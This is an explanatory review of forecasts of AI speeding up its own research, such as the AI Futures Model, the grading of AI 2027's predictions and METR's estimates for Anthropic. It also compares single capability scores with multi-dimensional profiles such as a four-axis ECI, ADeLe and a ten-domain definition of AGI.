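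The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier forecast's guessed gaps between milestones with one set of equations. In its three stages, AI automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Unlike that forecast, the model treats computing power for experiments as a separate input, allows for diminishing returns throughout and lets the supply of computers grow.

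In *AI 2027*, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if better taste were the only source of progress. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at a ratio of 0.7 and 13 years at a ratio of 1.2. The ratio was below 1 in 38% of simulations, so an explosion driven by taste alone is still possible in the new model but less likely than not. Takeoffs in the new model are faster than these ratios suggest because computing power also grows.

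With the central settings, the projected date of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to smaller effects from automation before that milestone, and about one year to the limited supply of computers for experiments. Part of the two-year change came from correcting an unnoticed assumption in the earlier model that software research never gets harder.

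### Where the single scale enters

The first milestone in these models still has to be dated, which is done by extending a trend on a capability scale. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, another supplement to *AI 2027*, extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it reached a length thought sufficient for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Model also used time horizon at first, although Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or it would take 100 years.

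The choice of curve matters as much as the threshold. The model's default setting makes each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Switching to steady exponential growth while keeping Kokotajlo's other settings delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets can move the milestone from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that time horizon may be too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

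*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to date the milestone, extrapolating AI companies' revenue and extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and took an uplift of 20 as the level of an Automated Coder. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

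This threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the starting point is uncertain. Kokotajlo took his lower bound for current uplift, 1.04, from a METR study of programmers. Starting there would add nearly five doublings and move the date to 2030. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging, though they had chosen the settings for all three. A reader also objected that no amount of uplift proves that AI can code without people, since someone who works 20 times as fast with a tool may still be needed.

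The August version also uses the ECI as its default measure of capability. It assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of index points, and that revenue rises tenfold for every 15 points. Any stretch or compression in the index therefore carries over into the forecast. The later stages also depend on taste in choosing experiments, and a model can gain points by getting better at mathematics without improving at this.

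### Several feedback loops, or slow adoption

A sequence of research milestones covers only one of the ways AI could speed up its own development. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that make chips and the equipment for them. Better software can spread to existing computers almost at once. A new chip design has to be manufactured first, and new factories take even longer.

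The three loops also need different abilities. An AI system could be excellent at research and still unable to operate a robot in a factory. The software loop could then run while the production loop stayed weak. If software improvements then hit diminishing returns, progress might slow until the other loops caught up. A single series of milestones can't represent this, because the loops could strengthen in different orders. The AI Futures Model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, and Lifland shortens his takeoff forecasts to account for this effect.

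Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI's effects do not follow closely from its abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use those products. They expect this last step to take decades in much of the economy, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned the whole factory around many small motors.

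This is a strong argument against assuming that AI will quickly transform hospitals or courts, where safety rules and legal responsibility slow change. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, which starts inside AI companies. These companies build the tools themselves, have staff who are keen to use them and need approval from few outsiders. Slow adoption elsewhere could still affect these companies by reducing the revenue that pays for their computers. GATE, a model from Epoch AI, makes research depend on investment in this way and predicts a less aggressive takeoff than Davidson's model does.

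### How *AI 2027* has fared so far

The scenario contained enough specific predictions for its makers to check them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
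| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Most of the qualitative predictions held up. Coding agents became widely useful in 2025, while agents for ordinary computer tasks struggled to find users.

The pace varied widely across the predictions behind the 65% figure. The SWE-bench Verified score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 of the 13 points predicted, a pace of 19%. The pace for METR's 80% time horizon was 66% against the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, and 104% against a corrected version. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The mean over individual predictions was 75%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders preferred to average over categories.

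In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the rise may come from using a different set of predictions. Some newer predictions had failed. The scenario has the Chinese government combining the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

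The graders use the pace to correct the scenario's dates. They count from April 2025, when the scenario came out, and take its date for the automation of coding to be the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At a pace of 75%, those 1.75 years become 2.33, which moves the date to the middle of 2027. At 90% the date is March 2027, and at 65% it is December. The method assumes that events will follow the scenario's order and that one pace applies to all of them. Slow progress on a benchmark and fast revenue growth can average out to a sensible pace that doesn't indicate how soon AI will automate research.

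#### The November reassessment

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, and calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under each of their own models, the chance of so large an effect by November had been at most 4%. Kokotajlo had previously seen a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but all the forecasters now expected one in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development.

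The figure of 1.7 covers all AI progress, while the speed-up of 1.9 that *AI 2027* gives for the end of 2026 covers software research only. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of AI progress to growing computing power. If AI leaves that half unchanged, raising the total to 1.7 requires software research to go 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the scenario's 1.9.

Several simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date fell to February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50% (thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). He also warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

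### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The causal link in these scenarios now has some direct evidence. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration, but this figure is sensitive to how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it has multiplied the pace by about 1.3 under the 1.4 estimate, compared with 1.7 under the 1.9 estimate.

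METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Progress from 2023 to 2025 could also have been unusually slow, Infobae reports, which would make it a poor baseline. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes it hard to argue that the company made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old rate, though thezvi notes that one could argue this from the public models alone. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which suggests that software did.

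By Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

This share is compatible with Anthropic's statement that it had seen no sustained doubling in its pace of development. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time, and nothing else had changed, research would have gone 1.35 times as fast. An overall speedup of 1.7 times would require AI to make the remaining 74% go at least 1.26 times as fast. This fits METR's finding that staff use the models mainly as assistants. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

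METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind several times during the investigation.

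OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached a milestone it had set for itself, the automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. In October, its agents still needed help with most four-to-eight-hour tasks, so people still have to supervise their work closely. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

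### Milestones that overlap

In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up research substantially once it can do all the coding. At Anthropic, research seems to have sped up while people were still directing the work and AI was contributing to many parts of it. The feedback the scenario predicts may therefore be real even though the milestone meant to trigger it has not clearly been reached. Forecasters have also changed the milestone. It was previously a superhuman coder, which had to meet exact requirements for speed and number of copies. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it had become the Automated Coder, defined as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. No company faces that choice, so outsiders can only estimate when one would make it.

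Coding and research taste may not arrive one after the other either. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. AI acquires that skill in the model's second stage, and the forecasters did not think the first stage was complete. OpenAI's intern doesn't fit neatly into either stage, because it does a little of everything in a research project before AI has fully taken over any one part.

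The boundary is harder to see with the newest models. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in November. In *AI #197* on thezvi, Mowshowitz judges the same model more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and says he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5.

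## How multi-dimensional measures are built and when they are needed

Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways. That judgment doesn't fit on a single capability scale, where a model can only be higher or lower. A capability profile, which scores a system's abilities separately, could show which abilities rose and which fell. Some researchers build profiles by inferring abilities from patterns in benchmark scores. Others rate what each question demands, or test every ability listed in a theory of human intelligence.

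### Multidimensional item response theory

The ECI's formula gives each model one capability. Multidimensional item response theory gives it several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Each benchmark has a loading for every ability, which sets how much that ability counts, and a difficulty d. With two abilities, the probability of success is:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

A test of questions about charts draws on both vision and arithmetic. If both loadings are 1 and the difficulty is 0, a model with a vision ability of 2 and an arithmetic ability of −2 has a 50% chance of success, because the two values cancel out. A model with an ability of 0 in both has the same chance.

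This is a compensatory model, in which strength in one ability offsets weakness in another. It suits tasks that can be solved in more than one way. For example, a person can give the distance between two cities by remembering it or by calculating it from their coordinates. The compensatory model suits the chart test less well, because an AI system that misreads the chart will usually get the wrong answer however good its arithmetic is.

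A non-compensatory model gives each ability its own curve and multiplies the results:

P = σ(θ₁ − d₁) × σ(θ₂ − d₂)

The table compares the two formulas, with every difficulty at 0.

| Vision, arithmetic | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 2, −2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3, −2 | 73% | 11% |
| 2, −1 | 73% | 24% |

Under the sum, an extra unit of vision helps the uneven model as much as an extra unit of arithmetic. Under the product, better vision barely helps and could never raise the success rate above 12%. Two people who agree on a model's profile could therefore still disagree about what it can do if they combine its dimensions differently.

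It is often impossible to tell from test scores which formula is right. If every model is as good at vision as it is at arithmetic, both formulas describe a curve that rises with a single number, and either can fit the data. Distinguishing the formulas requires scores from models that are better at one skill than the other.

### A four-axis version of the Epoch index

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which had earlier placed human tiers on a one-dimensional scale, published a version of the ECI with four abilities in September 2026. It uses the compensatory formula, adjusted for guessing:

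expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score expected from guessing. On a test with four options per question, g is 0.25, so a test-taker whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 62.5%.

The lab also tried a non-compensatory version, but the fit never converged. A compromise between the compensatory and non-compensatory versions converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions. These results may reflect the data more than whether abilities really compensate for one another.

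The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading AI models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | Above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists |
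| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, ARC (AI2) | Below people, but only older models took these tests |

The lab thinks the science benchmarks reward broad recall more than the ability to do research. People with doctorates in the field scored 43% on WMDP's chemistry questions, compared with 81% for the best model. Every model since 2023 is above all the human tiers on the science axis, though few people would have trusted a 2023 model over a committee of scientists.

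#### The gain in fit

To compare versions, the lab estimated the probability that each one would assign to every actual score without having seen that score, then added up the logarithms of these probabilities. Doubling the probability of one result adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to a version's total. The four-axis version's total was about 1,000 higher than the one-dimensional version's, with a standard error of 33. This difference is equivalent to more than 1,400 such doublings across the whole data set.

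Three axes did 191 worse than four, so most of the gain came from going beyond a single axis. Some of it probably comes from including people, because the one-dimensional version had to fit both the puzzles that people find easy and the science questions that models find easy, and no single ordering of difficulty can fit both. The gain for AI models alone is likely to be smaller. Several factors also predicted better in Zhu's test, which covered only models, but the improvement was 3.7 percentage points of variance.

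The analysis also counted each reasoning-time setting of a model as a separate model, so a missing score often had a near-copy elsewhere in the data. This may have made the more flexible version look better than it would on a new model.

#### What the extra axes cost

The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. If six tests measure one ability, and each has an error of 1 unit, their average has an error of 1/√6, or 0.41. If the six tests are instead spread evenly over four abilities, the error for each ability doubles to 0.82. Reducing the error to 0.41 for all four abilities would require 24 tests.

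With so little data, repeated runs of the fit settled on two different sets of axes. The lab had to add two assumptions before the runs agreed:

- **Human tiers:** a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as its members.
- **Model families:** each new release probably improves on the one before, and by more if the gap between them is longer. The data can override this.

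The assumption about people is the same as the common-order claim. Under the model, a chemist with a doctorate may be no better at visual puzzles than an engineering graduate, but cannot be worse.

It also strongly affects where the tiers are placed. The lab has no scores for domain experts or top performers on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the benchmarks that define fluid intelligence. Its forecast that AI will reach domain experts on this axis by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 therefore depends heavily on where the assumptions place these two groups. The agentic axis has a similar problem, because none of the human scores come from its three typical benchmarks.

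Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently from the other six. On the agentic axis, these four runs placed the tiers 2.7 units lower on average, so AI would soon pass all of them. In the other six, AI wouldn't reach the committee of experts until mid-2027. On fluid intelligence, the four runs placed the best models below the average human instead of above. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so more runs won't resolve the disagreement, but better human data might.

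### ADeLe and the demands of each question

An alternative is to define the abilities before looking at any scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make on whoever answers it. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds. Five are kinds of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes to answer. The work has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which is named after the resulting set of annotated questions.

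Each demand is rated from 0 to 5 or more. For example, a classic psychological test asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way, producing 289,944 ratings. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

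#### Reading an ability from the ratings

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues take the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than natural science. They group these by level, calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama 3.1 405B, about 3,800 questions qualified and its ability was 4.3.

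This measure is less sensitive than an average score to the choice of questions. Llama answered 62% of those questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest ones 500 times would push its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its measured ability. Adding other models to the data wouldn't change that ability either, but it can shift every model's value on the ECI.

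The profiles also help explain failures. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5, but Zhou and colleagues would predict failure because the second ability falls short. This reasoning is non-compensatory, meaning that a surplus in one ability does not make up for a shortfall in another.

Among the 15 models tested, larger ones mainly had more knowledge. Reasoning models were better at logic and quantities, as expected, but also at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The last result is tentative, because only about 300 questions tested it.

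#### Accuracy on unseen tasks

Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple predictor for each model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared these with two predictors that use the question's text: a language model fine-tuned for this task, and a method based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a predictor separates right answers from wrong ones.

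| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings and the fine-tuned model had the same AUC, but the ratings predicted better on new ones. The success rates they predicted were also more accurate. On average, these were off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, compared with 4 for the fine-tuned model, and by 4 points on new benchmarks, compared with 12. The ratings' AUC on new benchmarks still varied a lot depending on which model's success was being predicted. It was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, partly because the collection had few questions hard enough to challenge o1.

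The result supports rating tasks by their demands, but it isn't evidence that models have 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues got comparably good predictions from just six of the ratings, and some of the demands have correlations above 0.8 with each other.

#### Newer models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab later combined the 18 demands into ten groups and plotted profiles of 21 models by release date. The leading models had improved in every group, mostly at a steady rate, and had passed level 5 in all ten. For most kinds of knowledge, level 5 means being able to answer half of the questions that require graduate study. The leading models overtook the top fifth of 13- to 14-year-old students between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in the seven groups where a comparison was possible.

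Volume, the rating for how long a question takes, can be compared with METR's time horizons. Above the lowest levels, each level represents about ten times as much human time as the one before. A straight line on this scale therefore means exponential growth in minutes, which agrees with METR's trend.

The values above 5 are much less certain than the trend, because the collection has no questions rated above 5 and so can't show where a strong model starts to fail. Zhou and colleagues' fit also assumes a success rate of zero at level 20 and gives that assumption half the weight. If a model still answers most level 5 questions correctly, its estimated ability depends largely on this assumption. The data also leave out Claude models, images and work with software tools.

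The method may also make a model's abilities look more even than they are. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science will probably fail a question that demands 4 in formal science and 3 in natural science, because its natural science is too weak. But the method counts the failure against formal science, because that is the question's highest demand. The steady rise in all ten groups is therefore good evidence that abilities have grown together, but weaker evidence about how uneven they remain.

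### The ten-domain definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides the abilities this requires into ten domains worth 10 points each. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis of human test scores.

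| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled, but three domains didn't improve. GPT-5 still scored 0 for storing new long-term memories, so it couldn't learn from one conversation and apply the lesson in the next. The 57% total doesn't show this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for the same reason. An AI with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gains 9 points from the two.

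Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the total can mislead. They warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores. A total of 100% can't mislead in this way, because it requires full marks in every domain. The method of combining domains therefore matters only for judging how far a system is from 100%.

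Weaknesses can also be hard to see in use, because models work around them. A model that can't form lasting memories can keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. This workaround may be enough for a task that lasts an hour, but it fails when the work depends on weeks of accumulated experience. So whether a strength makes up for a weakness can depend on how long the task is.

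#### Stricter averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the simple average with a family of averages that penalise weak domains to different degrees:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For scores of 90 and 10, these three means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, while he puts GPT-5's simple average at 58%.

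The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores at or near zero. A single zero would make it zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% corresponds to replacing its zero for memory storage with one-millionth of full marks. Replacing that zero with 1% instead would raise the mean to about 39%, although a score of 1% is hardly better than zero. If GPT-5 scored 30% on memory storage, its geometric mean would be about 55%, while its simple average would rise by only 3 points.

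Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because it is closer to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. But the two percentages measure different things, so their closeness is weak support. A stricter average is still one number, and it weighs a given weakness the same way for every task.

#### Whether human domains suit AI

The list of domains is also open to dispute. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative about AI, yet these two make up a fifth of the ten-domain total. Psychologists arrived at the domains by studying how people differ, and AI systems may differ from one another in other ways.

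*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises the definition for specifying exactly whom it compares AI with. It adds that the definition doesn't state whether doing the tasks when prompted is enough. People can also grade the tasks by hand, so two graders may give the same system different profiles.

### What a usable profile requires

Any profile needs enough questions on each ability, and researchers can reduce the number by choosing them well. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive testing, which picks each question based on the earlier answers. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 questions, about 31 questions were enough to measure a model with 95% reliability. If each of ADeLe's 18 abilities also took 31 questions, a profile would take about 560. The true number is probably higher, because most questions draw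 on several abilities.

Faulty questions are also a problem. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K are defective. In one case, "$7" was marked correct but "$7.00" was marked wrong. Removing the defective questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from ninth to second among 11 models. In a profile, a low score caused by faulty questions would look like a weakness in mathematics, and this mistake is easier to make when the profile has fewer questions for each ability.

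A profile of separate ability scores can be worse than a single score if it is built from too little data. Whether a profile is worth building depends on whether the abilities have improved together, whether strength in one can offset weakness in another on the task at hand, and whether the differences between scores are larger than their measurement errors.

### Choosing between one number and a profile

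A single number works fairly well for long-run trends. Epoch AI puts GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, at 155.1, with an interval of 153.0 to 157.2. That whole interval is below the one for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, so half a year of progress is visible despite the uncertainty. A profile would probably give the same answer, since the ADeLe profiles show every group of abilities rising. A profile becomes necessary to explain why a trend got steeper, because a shift in what the tests measure can look like faster progress.

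By contrast, when two models released within a few weeks of each other have almost the same overall score, they differ almost entirely in their profiles. But a buyer doesn't need a complete profile to choose between them. Testing both on a few hundred examples of the buyer's own work will usually be more informative than scores for 18 general abilities, provided someone can mark the answers reliably.

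Safety thresholds need a separate test for each danger. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI that can create pandemic pathogens or run complex cyberattacks on infrastructure could arrive before or after AGI, so a general capability score can't be used to predict when either ability will arrive. A model that lacks one of the skills an attack requires may still be dangerous, because a person may supply that skill.

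Jobs also tend to be non-compensatory, because an employer can't leave out the one essential task that an AI does badly. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and they exclude physical skills. Predicting which jobs AI can take over requires a list of each job's tasks, with the success rates of AI and people on each task.

Takeoff forecasts use a single number mainly to estimate when the first milestone will be reached. That is reasonable if the number has kept pace with the abilities needed for AI research. The timing of later stages depends on the slowest part of the research, so a forecast based on average ability would be too early if one research skill lagged behind.

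| Purpose | Is one number enough? | Error it risks | Data a profile would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | Usually, for direction and rough pace | Mistaking a change in the tests for a change in progress | The same questions for old and new models, at many levels of difficulty |
| Choice between models of the same period | Rarely | Buying a model that is worse at the buyer's own work | A marked sample of that work, with repeated attempts and costs |
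| Safety thresholds | No | Missing a dangerous skill in a model with a modest average | Direct tests of each danger and its necessary steps, including with human help |
| Job automation | No | Overlooking one essential task that AI can't do | A list of the job's tasks, with AI and human success rates on each |
| Takeoff forecasts | Only for a rough date for the first milestone | Assuming that every research skill improves at the same pace | The time spent on each part of AI research and AI's effect on it, measured repeatedly |
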